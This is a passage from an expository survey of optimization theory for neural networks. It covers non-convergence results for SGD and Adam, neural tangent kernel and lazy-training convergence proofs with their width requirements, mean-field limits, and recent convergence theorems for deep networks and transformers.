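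As Kawaguchi recounts, Blum and Rivest showed in 1992 that training even a very simple network is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every data set. The result doesn't show that any data set people care about is hard, and it depends on the network being small. With one hidden unit per example, the sorting construction of Zhang and colleagues quickly produces an exact fit.

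### Proofs that SGD and Adam miss the global minimum

Since 2024, Jentzen and several co-authors have proved that SGD, Adam and related methods fail to reach the global minimum in a range of settings, often with probability close to 1. Their proofs rely on dead units. If a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer outputs zero for every possible input at initialization, the gradient with respect to its weights is zero. These methods don't change a weight whose gradient has always been zero, so the unit stays dead throughout training. As the first layer gets wider, the chance that it contains several dead units approaches 1. If the best loss with those units dead is higher than the best loss with all units available, the run can't reach the global minimum.

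That last condition usually fails for an overparameterized network. In the two-example network above, if the starting weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, each unit starts dead with probability 3/8. With 100 units, about 37 never change during training, but the others can still fit both examples exactly.

Jentzen and Riekert's 2024 theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, ReLU or a related activation, and the squared population loss. The inputs must have a continuous density, and the network must be unable to represent the target function exactly. Under these conditions, the probability that the loss stays above its lowest value tends to 1 as the width grows, for any choice of step sizes. Jentzen and Riekert say that their assumption excludes the overparameterized regime.

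In *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) prove that, under squared training loss, a deep ReLU network with at least three dead units in its first hidden layer can't match the best loss of the full network if that best loss is above zero. The probability of missing the global minimum approaches 1 at least exponentially fast as the first layer widens or the depth grows. The theorem again excludes networks that can interpolate the training data. It also requires all the inputs to be different, which means a wide enough network could fit any fixed training set. The theorem can therefore apply to ever wider networks only if the training set grows with them.

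*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) drops the condition that the network can't represent the target. Its theorem covers fully connected networks of any size with a ReLU-like activation, as long as the best prediction is not the same for every input. The theorem is stated for the population loss, but this is the same as the training loss when the distribution consists of a finite training set, so the theorem covers overparameterized networks. However, its conclusion is much weaker. It establishes only that the probability of failure is above zero, because all the units in a layer might start dead. In the two-example network with 100 units, the probability that they all start dead is below 10⁻⁴².

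The probability of failure tends to 1 only for networks that are extremely deep for their width. A layer of l units that receives the outputs of l ReLU units is dead if all its l(l + 1) weights and thresholds start negative, which has probability 2^(−l(l+1)). At width 2 this is 1/64, so a network with 64 such layers has at least a 63 per cent chance of containing a dead one. At width 10, the same chance would require about 10³³ layers.

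None of these theorems shows that training ends with a loss much above the minimum. A network of 1,000 units with three dead ones, for example, is still as capable as a network of 997.

With squared loss, as with cross-entropy, a global minimum may not exist. Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses for gradient descent*, prove that one exists for the squared population loss of ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one input, if the target has a bounded slope. A target that jumps from 0 to 1 does not meet this condition. Two ReLU units can approximate the jump with a ramp of slope k. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss is then 1/(3k), which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

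### Why the shape of the loss does not settle the question

Gradient descent can fail to reach a global minimum even when the loss surface has no bad local minima. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) gives the example of a function whose every local minimum is global but which has bad valleys at infinity. Such a function could be a curve with its minimum at zero, a hill on each side, and beyond each hill a slope that descends forever towards a height above the minimum. A run that starts beyond a hill keeps going down but never reaches the minimum.

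Saddle points are a more common difficulty. Min and colleagues cite a proof by Lee and co-authors that gradient descent converges to a global minimum if every local minimum is global and the loss curves downwards in some direction at every saddle. The condition on saddles fails for networks with several hidden layers, and such analyses generally don't establish how long convergence takes.

Adding weights to the two-weight example shows how long a saddle can delay a run. With three weights, the loss is (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)²/2, and all its second derivatives at the origin are zero. If all the weights start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, gradient descent needs about 40 steps to bring two weights to 0.5, about 1,000 steps for three, 50,000 for four, and more than 10¹⁶ for ten. The run never stops completely, but with ten weights it would be indistinguishable in practice from one stuck in a bad minimum.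 Larger starting weights would avoid the delay. Furman and colleagues note that the guarantees of escape in polynomial time hold only for saddles with a downward-curving direction. They find much flatter saddles in tree tensor networks, which generalise deep linear networks, when the target is a parity function.

Conversely, a bad local minimum does not matter if training never reaches it. The two-example network has bad minima at every width, but with 100 units, a random initialization almost never leaves every unit dead. In some teacher-student experiments, where a perfect solution is known to exist, gradient descent still ends in bad minima, so the presence or rarity of bad minima does not predict where a run will end. Min and colleagues suggest that the loss may only need to be well behaved in the region the algorithm visits, and convergence proofs for very wide networks therefore track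 the weights from their random initialization.

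## Convergence proofs for very wide networks

In 2018, several groups proved that gradient descent from a random start drives the training loss of a non-linear network to zero if the network is wide enough. They tracked the network's outputs on the training examples during training and showed that, in a very wide network, the errors shrink almost exactly as they would in a linear model. They didn't need to show that the whole loss surface is free of places where gradient descent could get stuck. The explanation is weak for the networks people use, which are far narrower and don't appear to train this way.

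### From weights to outputs

Let Z be the list of the network's outputs on the n training examples, one per example, and let Y be the list of labels. The squared loss is L = ½‖Z − Y‖², half the sum of the squared errors. (Using the sum instead of the average changes only the time scale.) Suppose the steps are so small that training is effectively continuous, so the weights θ follow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This idealisation is called gradient flow.

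Let J be the matrix whose i-th row holds the slopes of output i in every weight. A small change dθ in the weights changes the outputs by J dθ, and by the chain rule the gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(Z − Y). Putting the two together gives

dZ/dt = −H(Z − Y), where H = JJᵀ.

The matrix H is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It has one row and one column per training example. The entry H_ij is the inner product of the gradients of outputs i and j, so it measures how much correcting the output on example j also shifts the output on example i.

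The loss then changes at the rate

dL/dt = −(Z − Y)ᵀH(Z − Y).

H has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss never rises. If its smallest eigenvalue stays at or above some λ > 0, the right-hand side is at most −λ‖Z − Y‖², which is −2λL, and therefore

L(t) ≤ e^(−2λt) L(0).

The loss falls to zero exponentially fast. Researchers call this a linear rate because the loss curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

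As Min and colleagues point out, nothing so far is specific to neural networks. Any differentiable model follows the same equation, and its training can stall above zero loss only if H has an eigenvalue at or near zero. The network of dead units in the previous section shows how that happens. Only the output bias affects its outputs on the two examples, and it affects both equally, so every entry of H is 1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The remaining errors are 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying H by this pair gives zero, so the outputs don't change. A convergence proof has to rule out such a stall throughout training.

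### A kernel for two examples

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(wᵣ·x, 0).

Each weight vector wᵣ starts with independent standard normal entries, and each output weight aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random. In the main version of the proof, gradient descent changes only the wᵣ. The gradient of the output on xᵢ with respect to wᵣ is aᵣxᵢ/√m if unit r is on for that input, and zero otherwise. Since aᵣ² = 1, H_ij is the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of units that are on for both inputs.

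With many units, this fraction comes close to the probability that a random weight vector has a positive product with both inputs. That probability is (π − φ)/(2π), where φ is the angle between them. So as the width grows, H at the start of training approaches a fixed matrix H^∞ with entries

H^∞_ij = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − φ_ij)/(2π).

For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, the diagonal entries are 1/2 and the off-diagonal entry is cos 60° times 1/3, or 1/6. The eigenvalues are therefore 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. At 10 degrees, the off-diagonal entry rises to about 0.465 and the eigenvalues become 0.965 and 0.035. The guaranteed rate of training depends on the smaller eigenvalue, so it is roughly ten times slower for the closer pair.

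Whether a run goes that slowly depends on the labels. The larger eigenvalue sets how fast the average of the two errors shrinks, and the smaller one sets how fast their difference shrinks. Suppose the outputs start at zero. If the labels are 1 and −1, all the error is in the difference, and the loss takes 6.9 units of time to fall by a factor of 100 at 60 degrees but 66 units at 10 degrees. If both labels are 1, the times are 3.5 and 2.4, so the closer pair is fit faster. Similar inputs are hard to fit only when they need different outputs. If the two inputs are identical, the smaller eigenvalue is zero and the difference never shrinks.

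Du and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue of H^∞, which they write λ₀, is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel. It can still be tiny. Jacot and colleagues used a network of width 10,000 to estimate the three largest eigenvalues for a batch of 512 MNIST digits. Divided by the number of examples, these were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. An error along the second eigenvector therefore takes about 42 times as long to shrink as one along the first. The other 509 eigenvalues are no larger than the third.

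### Why width keeps the kernel in place

The matrix H^∞ describes an infinitely wide network before training. For a finite network, the proof requires H to start close to H^∞ and stay close while the weights change.

At initialization, each entry of H is an average over m random units, so it approaches its expected value as m grows. If m is at least on the order of (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least 3λ₀/4.

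During training, H changes only when some unit switches on or off for some input. If no weight vector has moved further than a distance R, a unit can have switched for input xᵢ only if its value wᵣ·xᵢ started within R of zero. For an input of length 1, that starting value has a standard normal distribution, so the chance that it lies within R of zero is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. Few units therefore switch when R is small. Du and colleagues calculate that if R is below a small constant times δλ₀/n², the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2.

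It remains to bound how far the weights travel. The factor 1/√m in the network's formula also appears in the gradient for each unit, so every unit moves slowly. And because the errors shrink exponentially, the total distance is finite even in an endless run. Integrating the speed gives a distance of at most the order of

√n ‖Z(0) − Y‖ / (λ₀√m).

A unit that moves by about 1/√m changes the output by only about 1/m, because the sum over units is also multiplied by 1/√m. But there are m such units, and if their changes all move the output in a useful direction, the combined effect is of order 1, so a very wide network can fit its labels even though no single unit changes much.

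The eigenvalue stays large if the weights stay near their starting values, but the bound on how far the weights move assumes that the eigenvalue stays large. Both can be proved together by contradiction. Suppose some unit eventually travels a distance R from its start, and consider the first time this happens. Until then every unit was within R of its start, so the smallest eigenvalue was at least λ₀/2 and the bound on the distance applied. If m is large enough for that bound to be less than R, the unit cannot have travelled R, which is a contradiction. So no unit ever travels that far, the smallest eigenvalue never falls below λ₀/2, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).

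Comparing the two distances gives the width. With probability close to 1, ‖Z(0) − Y‖ is at most of the order of √(n/δ), so the weights travel at most about n/(λ₀√(δm)), and this has to be less than a small multiple of δλ₀/n². Solving for m gives a sufficient width of the order of

n⁶ / (λ₀⁴δ³).

The distance travelled grows like n and the permitted distance shrinks like 1/n², so √m must grow like n³, and m like n⁶.

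### Finite steps and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

Real gradient descent takes steps of a definite size. The usual tool for handling them is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. For a loss whose lowest value is zero, it is the condition that for some μ > 0,

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μL(θ).

In a region where this condition holds, the gradient can't be zero while the loss is above zero, so the region contains no saddle points or bad local minima. The loss need not be convex and can have many global minima.

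The PL inequality holds with μ = λ when the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel H is at least λ. The gradient is Jᵀ(Z − Y), so its squared length is (Z − Y)ᵀH(Z − Y), which is then at least λ‖Z − Y‖² = 2λL.

Min and colleagues set out the standard proof that gradient descent converges under this condition. Assume that the gradient changes by no more than β times the distance moved, as in the classical theorem cited in the first section. One step of size η then gives

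L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) − (η − βη²/2)‖∇L(θₜ)‖².

The term with η is the drop that the slope predicts, and the term with η² is the most that curvature can take back. At η = 1/β the bracket equals 1/(2β), and the PL inequality turns the result into

L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − μ/β) L(θₜ).

Every step therefore removes at least a fraction μ/β of the remaining loss. The two-input example shows how much a small ratio slows training. With the kernel held fixed, one step multiplies the error along each eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue, so η can't be much larger than one over the largest eigenvalue. With η set to exactly that value and labels 1 and −1, the loss falls by a factor of 100 in 4 steps at 60 degrees and in 63 steps at 10 degrees.

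Both assumptions can hold near a neural network's initial weights, though neither holds over all possible weights. The proof shows by induction that gradient descent stays in the region where they hold. If the loss has shrunk at the claimed rate up to step k, the weights are still close to their initial values, so the next step also shrinks the loss at that rate.

ReLU networks are harder to analyze because their gradient jumps when a unit switches, so no finite β exists. Du and colleagues separate out the few units that could switch during training and show that their total effect is a small error. They conclude that gradient descent with a step size η of order at most λ₀/n² multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2 at each step. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, replace the smoothness assumption with a weaker one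 called semi-smoothness, which adds an error term proportional to the length of the step rather than its square. This term matters less as the network gets wider.

### The theorems of 2018 and 2019

Jacot and colleagues proved the first of these results, for fully connected networks of any depth with a smooth activation function. As the layer widths grow to infinity one after another, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed matrix that depends only on the inputs, the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. In this limit, the kernel also stays constant over any finite training time. If the network has at least one hidden layer, the activation function is not a polynomial and the inputs have equal length, the limiting kernel has no zero eigenvalue on distinct examples.

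The theorem holds the training time fixed as the width grows, so it does not establish how a finite network behaves in the long run. Du and colleagues proved a long-run result for networks with one hidden layer in 2018. Li and Liang had already proved a result for such networks, based on the observation that most units never switch, but the width they required grew as the target loss shrank. Du and colleagues require a width of n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), which does not depend on the target loss, so training can bring the loss of a single network arbitrarily close to zero. The same proof applies when gradient flow trains both layers, but the width must be larger by a logarithmic factor.

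*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the argument to deep networks with smooth activations, training every layer. The kernel of a finite network differs slightly from the limiting one, and each further layer can magnify the difference by a constant factor, so the width the proof requires for a plain network grows exponentially with depth. In a residual network, where each layer adds a small correction to its input instead of replacing it, the factor per layer is only about 1 + c/D in a network of D layers. The product of D such factors stays below e^c however deep the network is, so the required width grows only polynomially. The paper proves the same for convolutional residual networks, with a further factor in the width that depends on the number of image patches.

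By controlling the growth from layer to layer more carefully, Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that plain ReLU networks don't need exponential width either. Their only condition on the data is that any two inputs are at least a distance s apart. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018) weakens this condition for two-class problems, requiring separation only between inputs with different labels. In the two-input calculation, close inputs with equal labels caused no delay, which suggests why the weaker condition can be enough.

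In the table, D is the number of layers, ε is the target loss, and "poly" stands for a polynomial in the quantities listed. The widths leave out constant factors.

| Proof | Network | Loss | Sufficient width | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | Fully connected, smooth activation | Squared, among others | Infinite | Kernel constant over any finite time |
| Du and colleagues, 2018 | One hidden ReLU layer | Squared | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | Loss shrinks by a fixed fraction per step |
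| Du and colleagues, 2019 | Fully connected, smooth activation | Squared | n⁴ × 2^(O(D)), times a factor from the data | Loss shrinks by a fixed fraction per step |
| Du and colleagues, 2019 | Residual, smooth activation | Squared | n⁴D², times a factor from the data | Loss shrinks by a fixed fraction per step |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep ReLU, including convolutional and residual | Squared, with extensions to others | poly(n, D, 1/s) | Loss ε in poly(n, D, 1/s) × log(1/ε) steps |
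| Zou and colleagues | Deep ReLU, two classes | A family that includes cross-entropy | poly(n, D, 1/s), more for some losses as ε falls | Zero classification error in poly(n, D, 1/s) steps |

Allen-Zhu and colleagues and Zou and colleagues also prove convergence for SGD. Minibatch noise normally slows SGD near a minimum, so the number of steps grows as a power of 1/ε instead of as log(1/ε). Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain that this slowdown doesn't occur when a single setting of the weights minimises the loss on every example. The gradient of every minibatch vanishes there, so the noise shrinks to zero along with the loss.

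Their main theorem covers the case where the first and last layers stay at their random starting values and only the layers between are trained. They chose this setup so that any reduction in loss comes from training the hidden layers. In some settings, training all the layers together is equivalent to training the last layer alone, which is a convex problem.

Cross-entropy is harder to bring near zero than squared loss. For cross-entropy, the width condition of Zou and colleagues contains a factor proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the target loss. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will bring the loss of a fixed-width network arbitrarily close to zero, although polynomial width is enough for the network to classify every training example correctly. This is probably because cross-entropy approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, while the proof requires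 them to stay close to their starting values.

### How wide the networks would have to be

For 1,000 training examples, the factor n⁶ in the first theorem of Du and colleagues is 10¹⁸. The diagonal entries of H^∞ are all 1/2 for inputs of length 1, so λ₀ can't be more than 1/2, and 1/λ₀⁴ is at least 16. Allowing a 10 per cent chance of failure contributes another factor of 1,000. The product of these factors is at least 1.6 × 10²² hidden units, not including the constant that the formula omits.

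Even at 10¹⁸ units, storing one 32-bit number per unit would take four million terabytes. By comparison, the network with one hidden layer that Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 random labels had 512 units. Wide ResNet, an image classifier that Du and colleagues mention as an example of heavy overparameterization, has about 100 weights per training example. At that ratio, a network for 1,000 examples would have 100,000 weights.

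The 2019 theorem lowers the required width from n⁶ to n⁴, which is still 10¹² units for 1,000 examples. In that paper, Du and colleagues concede that in realistic networks the number of parameters, not the width, is a large multiple of n, and they list closing this gap as an important open problem.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues don't state their exponents in the main theorem. Du and colleagues read the proof as requiring a width of about n³⁰D³⁰, or 10⁹⁰ for 1,000 examples even with a single layer, though they caution that the two papers describe the data differently, so the comparison isn't fair. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are large and might not apply in practice, and they attribute most of the size to the worst-case treatment of ReLU's kinks. Microsoft Research's popular account, *A Deep Learning Theory*, presents the result as covering state-of-the-art architectures,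 which is fair for the types of layer but not for their widths.

All these widths are sufficient for convergence, but they are a poor guide to the width gradient descent needs. The first proof of Du and colleagues bounds the change in H by adding up the sizes of the changes in all n² entries, which assumes the worst case. It also uses only the simplest probability inequalities, and Du and colleagues expected better ones to reduce the width. In their experiment, they fitted random numerical labels to 1,000 random points on a sphere, necessarily with far fewer than 10¹⁸ units. Wider networks converged faster, switched a smaller share of their units and moved less from their starting weights, as the theory predicts.

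The measured width requirement also grows far more slowly with the amount of data than the n⁶ bound does. When Attri and Guth doubled the number of random labels, the network had to be about 1.3 times as wide, whereas the bound grows by a factor of 64. A sharper analysis could narrow this gap, but part of it may remain because ordinary networks don't fit their data in the way the proofs describe.

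### Nearly linear training

Once H stays constant, the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation at the start,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This function is linear in θ but still non-linear in x. Squared loss is therefore convex in the weights, and a positive smallest eigenvalue of H ensures that a perfect fit exists. The proofs handle non-convexity by showing that the weights stay too close to their initial values for it to matter. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training.

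The explanation covers arbitrary labels because H depends on the inputs and not on Y. Labels enter the proofs only through the size of the initial error, so a random labelling gets the same guarantee as the true one. The theory also suggests why networks take longer to fit random labels. True labels tend to agree on similar images, which puts much of the error along the fast directions, while random labels put more of it along the slow ones. This is consistent with random labels taking longer to fit, but it doesn't reproduce any measured training time.

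But a fixed kernel also limits what the network can learn. If the outputs start near zero, a fully trained network in this regime predicts h(x)ᵀH⁻¹Y on a new input x, where h(x) lists the kernel's values between x and each training example. This is kernel regression, a classical method that combines the training labels using weights derived from a similarity measure. Here the architecture and random initialization determine the similarity measure, and training does not adapt it to the data.

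Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that this behaviour comes from the scale of the model more than from its width. Their criterion for squared loss is that training is lazy if

κ = ‖Z(0) − Y‖ × ‖second derivatives of Z‖ / ‖first derivatives of Z‖²

is much smaller than 1 at the start. The loss can then fall a long way before the first derivatives, and with them the kernel, have changed noticeably.

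The two-weight example from the previous section shows this. Its output is w₁w₂ and the label is 1, so H is the single number w₁² + w₂². Under gradient flow from (10, 0), where κ is 0.01, H rises only from 100 to 100.02 as the loss falls to zero. From (0.01, 0.01), where κ is about 5,000, H grows from 0.0002 to 2, a factor of 10,000. Both runs reach a global minimum, but a proof that relies on a nearly constant kernel applies only to the first.

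Chizat and colleagues prove that multiplying a smooth model's output by a large enough constant makes its training lazy if the output starts at or near zero. If the model can also fit any small change in its initial outputs, gradient flow takes the loss to zero exponentially fast. For networks with one hidden layer, the scale depends on the factor in front of the sum over units. Training becomes lazy as the width m grows if this factor is 1/√m, as in the proof of Du and colleagues, but not if it is 1/m.

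Lazy training helps gradient descent reach a global minimum only if the model is overparameterized. Chizat and colleagues show that when the model can't fit every possible set of outputs near its starting point, lazy training still converges, but in general only to a local minimum. Weights further away may give a lower loss, but lazy training doesn't reach them.

Experiments by Chizat and colleagues suggest that practical networks are not lazy. In one, a network with three hidden units generated the labels, and a larger ReLU network learned from them. The larger network reached nearly zero training loss with both small and large starting weights. With small starting weights, its units lined up with the three in the first network, while with large ones they hardly moved. In 100 dimensions, the error on new inputs rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at exactly the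 error of the linearised model. Chizat and colleagues also made standard convolutional image networks lazier by rescaling them. Performance fell until the networks did no better than some classical linear methods.

These results concern performance on new data, so they don't show that lazy networks fail to minimise their training loss. But they indicate that ordinary networks leave the regime in which the theorems guarantee a fit. Direct observations of the kernel also suggest this. Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks for 200 steps and compared the kernel before and after. It stayed almost fixed at width 10,000, but its values visibly grew at width 500.

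A kernel that changes during training does not necessarily hurt optimization. The PL inequality requires the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay above some positive number, and a growing kernel can satisfy that more easily than a fixed one. In another experiment, Jacot and colleagues observed that narrower networks converged faster than wide ones, and they suggest that the kernel's growth may be the reason, since it acts like a larger step size.

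Allen-Zhu and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in a realistic training run of VGG19, a 19-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. They note that in practice the weights often move farther than their theorem allows. Yet at each of the six points they plotted between epochs 5 and 160, the gradient was still large enough for a descent step to lower the loss. The plots don't measure the smallest eigenvalue, and each shows only two of millions of directions, so they are only a hint that the inequality holds outside the kernel regime.

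## Convergence proofs for networks closer to those in use

When the weights move far from their starting values, the kernel H changes too, so a convergence proof needs another way to show that the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above zero while the loss is still high. Several theorems since 2018 provide one, but none proves that an ordinary network with an ordinary random initialization reaches a global minimum in a realistic time.

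### Neurons as a moving distribution

A network with one hidden layer doesn't become lazy as it widens if the factor in front of its sum is 1/m instead of 1/√m. Its output is then an average over the m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

so it depends only on how the pairs (aⱼ, wⱼ) are distributed. In the limit of infinite width, training moves a continuous distribution of units. This is the mean-field limit. Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, describe it as treating neurons as particles, and they note that it permits feature learning, which the kernel regime does not.

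The output is linear in the distribution, because mixing two distributions in equal parts averages their outputs. Squared loss is therefore convex in the distribution, although it isn't convex in the weights. For each possible unit (a, w), define

V(a, w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) a φ(w·xᵢ).

If V is negative for some unit, adding a few units of that kind would lower the loss. Because a can be positive or negative, the loss is at its minimum exactly when V is zero for every possible unit. Gradient descent moves each existing unit downhill on V, and V changes as the errors change.

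Training can still stall if no units are where V has a slope. Suppose the inputs are 1 and −1, both with label 1, and each unit computes max(wx, 0). If every a and w starts small and positive, all the units output zero on the input −1. Training then fits the first example, but the network's output on the second stays at zero, however many units there are. If some units start with negative w and positive a, they can fit the second example.

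Chizat and Bach used this observation in 2018 to prove that if the initial units point in every direction and their distribution converges under gradient flow, it converges to a global minimum. Gradient flow moves the units continuously, so it can't empty any direction in a finite time. If the distribution approached a stationary state above the minimum, V would be non-zero in some direction, and the units near that direction would grow and carry the distribution away again.

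The theorem gives no rate and assumes that the distribution converges. It also requires infinitely many units, and covering all directions even roughly takes a number of units that grows exponentially with the input dimension. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen showed, also in 2018, that SGD on a finite but wide network follows the limiting distribution for a limited time. Their bound on the gap between the two can grow exponentially with training time, so a result about the limit of infinite training time doesn't carry over to a network of fixed width.

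For deep networks, Yang and Hu proposed the maximal-update parametrization, which sets each layer's starting weights and step size so that training still changes the layer's activations by a noticeable but bounded amount as the width grows. Chen and co-authors proved in 2025 that, in infinitely wide networks with this parametrization, the hidden features of different examples change during training but stay linearly independent. The gradient of the output layer can therefore be zero only if all the errors are zero, so any point to which SGD converges is a global minimum. As with one hidden layer, the theorem does not establish that SGD converges, or how fast.

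### Where the kernel can fail

At finite width, the kernel has a zero eigenvalue at singular points, where the gradients of the n outputs are linearly dependent. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, credits Liu, Zhu and Belkin with showing that overparameterized networks satisfy the PL inequality outside certain singular regions. With p weights, the singular set typically has p − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole space, so the difference grows as weights are added. In the two-weight example, where the output is w₁w₂ and H is w₁² + w₂², the formula gives two fewer dimensions than the plane, which matches the singular set, the origin.

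But the constant in the PL inequality varies across parameter space, and no single positive constant works everywhere outside the singular set. A proof still has to show that training stays far enough from the singular set, or at least doesn't stay near it for long.

### Parameters in proportion to the data

In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) claim to prove convergence for networks of practical size. They read earlier theorems for deep networks as requiring at least n⁸ parameters for n training examples, or about 4 × 10³⁷ for 50,000 examples. Yet an 18-layer residual network with about 11.2 million parameters reached 100 per cent training accuracy on every image set they tried, including 50,000 images of random pixels with random labels.

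Their theorem requires a number of parameters proportional to n, apart from logarithmic factors and terms that depend on depth and input size. This is nearly optimal. They prove that if each label consists of m numbers, a network with fewer than nm parameters can't fit every data set to arbitrary accuracy with bounded weights.

The proof allows each weight its own step size and sets it to zero in every layer except the last, so the hidden layers keep their random starting values. Training only the output weights is a convex problem. Because the last hidden layer has at least about n units, these weights alone can almost always fit the data, as in the results on bad valleys. The parameter count stays low because the layer before the wide one needs only about log n units.

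The theorem applies to networks with a realistic number of parameters, but their shape and training method are unusual. When Kawaguchi and Huang built such a network for MNIST, they gave the last hidden layer 4n units, or 240,000 for the full training set. The residual network in their other experiment does not follow this design. The theorem also stays within the kernel regime, because the kernel of the trained weights never changes.

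The guaranteed convergence can also be very slow. After t steps, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times the squared distance from the starting weights to a solution, divided by t. That distance can be enormous if the hidden features of different examples are nearly dependent. For example, if two examples have features (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) and labels 1 and −1, the output weights have to be 1 and −2,000, and their squared distance from zero is about four million. The theorem also doesn't cover cross-entropy with a single correct label per input, because its definition of success requires a minimum to exist, and this loss has none.

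### A test at the starting point

Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a condition that one can check before training. For a non-negative loss L, a starting point θ₀ and a radius r, let α be the smallest value of ‖∇L‖²/L within distance r of θ₀, ignoring points where L is already zero. If

4L(θ₀) < r²α,

then gradient flow stays within that distance and converges to a point of zero loss, with L falling at least as fast as e^(−αt). Gradient descent with a small enough constant step does the same at a similar rate. The existence of a zero-loss point nearby is part of the conclusion, so nobody has to know in advance that one exists.

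The reason is that a run satisfying the condition can't travel far. The weights move at speed ‖∇L‖, and √L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖²/(2√L), which is at least (√α/2)‖∇L‖. Each unit of distance therefore lowers √L by at least √α/2. Since √L can't go below zero, the path is at most 2√(L(θ₀)/α) long, and the condition makes this less than r.

In the two-weight example, ‖∇L‖²/L is 2(w₁² + w₂²). The condition holds at (10, 0). For starting points (a, a) with positive a, it holds only when a is between about 0.82 and 1.41. Gradient descent with small steps also reaches a global minimum from (0.01, 0.01), where the condition does not hold, so not meeting the condition is no evidence that a run will fail.

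Chatterjee uses the condition to prove convergence for deep networks of any fixed width, with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions. The inputs must be linearly independent, so there can't be more examples than numbers in each input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the theorem can cover at most 3,072 of the 50,000 training images. Even a linear model can fit any numerical labels exactly when the inputs are linearly independent.

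The starting point is also special, with the first layer's weights and all the biases set to zero, positive weights between hidden layers, and large positive output weights. The positive signs prevent the contributions of different paths through the network from cancelling. The network initially outputs zero on every input, so larger output weights raise α without raising the initial loss, and the condition holds once they are large enough. But larger output weights also reduce how far the weights need to move, much like the rescaling that made training lazy for Chizat and colleagues.

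Chatterjee does not present the positive start as a model of ordinary initialization and does not claim a guarantee for data with many more examples than input dimensions. In experiments, networks of the same width trained substantially faster from this start than from standard random starts, so it may be useful in its own right.

### Almost every start

Wang's theorems of June 2026 cover networks built from residual blocks, including pre-normalized transformers, which normalize the input to each attention and feedforward block. The functions inside the blocks must be analytic, meaning that near every point they equal a convergent power series. This allows GELU, SiLU, tanh, softmax attention and layer normalization, but not ReLU. The theorems assume training with squared loss, a constant step size and every example at each step, whereas language models are normally trained with cross-entropy,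 minibatches and Adam.

The only condition on width is that the hidden layer of the transformer's last feedforward block must have more than nd units, where d is the number of values in each input and output. All the other layers can be narrow. This is far milder than the n³⁰ of some kernel proofs, but for 50,000 inputs of 3,072 values each, the block would still need about 154 million units and nearly a trillion weights. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, call the requirement highly unrealistic.

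The proof uses the fact that an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution lands in with probability zero. The determinant of the kernel is analytic, so one case where it is non-zero is enough to show that it is non-zero almost everywhere. The width condition makes it possible to find such a case.

A run could still start at a good point and step onto a bad one. Wang rules this out by tracing the bad set backwards. With at most finitely many exceptions, any step size in the allowed range has the property that only a set of measure zero lands in the bad set after one step. The same is then true after two steps, three steps and so on. A countable union of such sets still has measure zero, so almost every start avoids the bad set at every step. (The theorem also permits an arbitrarily small rescaling of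 the blocks, once, before training.)

Write μₛ for the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel at step s, and β for a bound on how fast the gradient changes in the region the run can reach. The argument shows that μₛ is positive at every step, and the loss after k steps is at most

L(θ₀) × Π (1 − η(1 − ηβ/2) · 2μₛ/n),

where the product runs over steps 0 to k − 1. This holds for as long as the norm of the gradient exceeds a chosen tolerance ε. Wang's first theorem concludes that gradient descent reaches the region where the gradient norm is at most ε.

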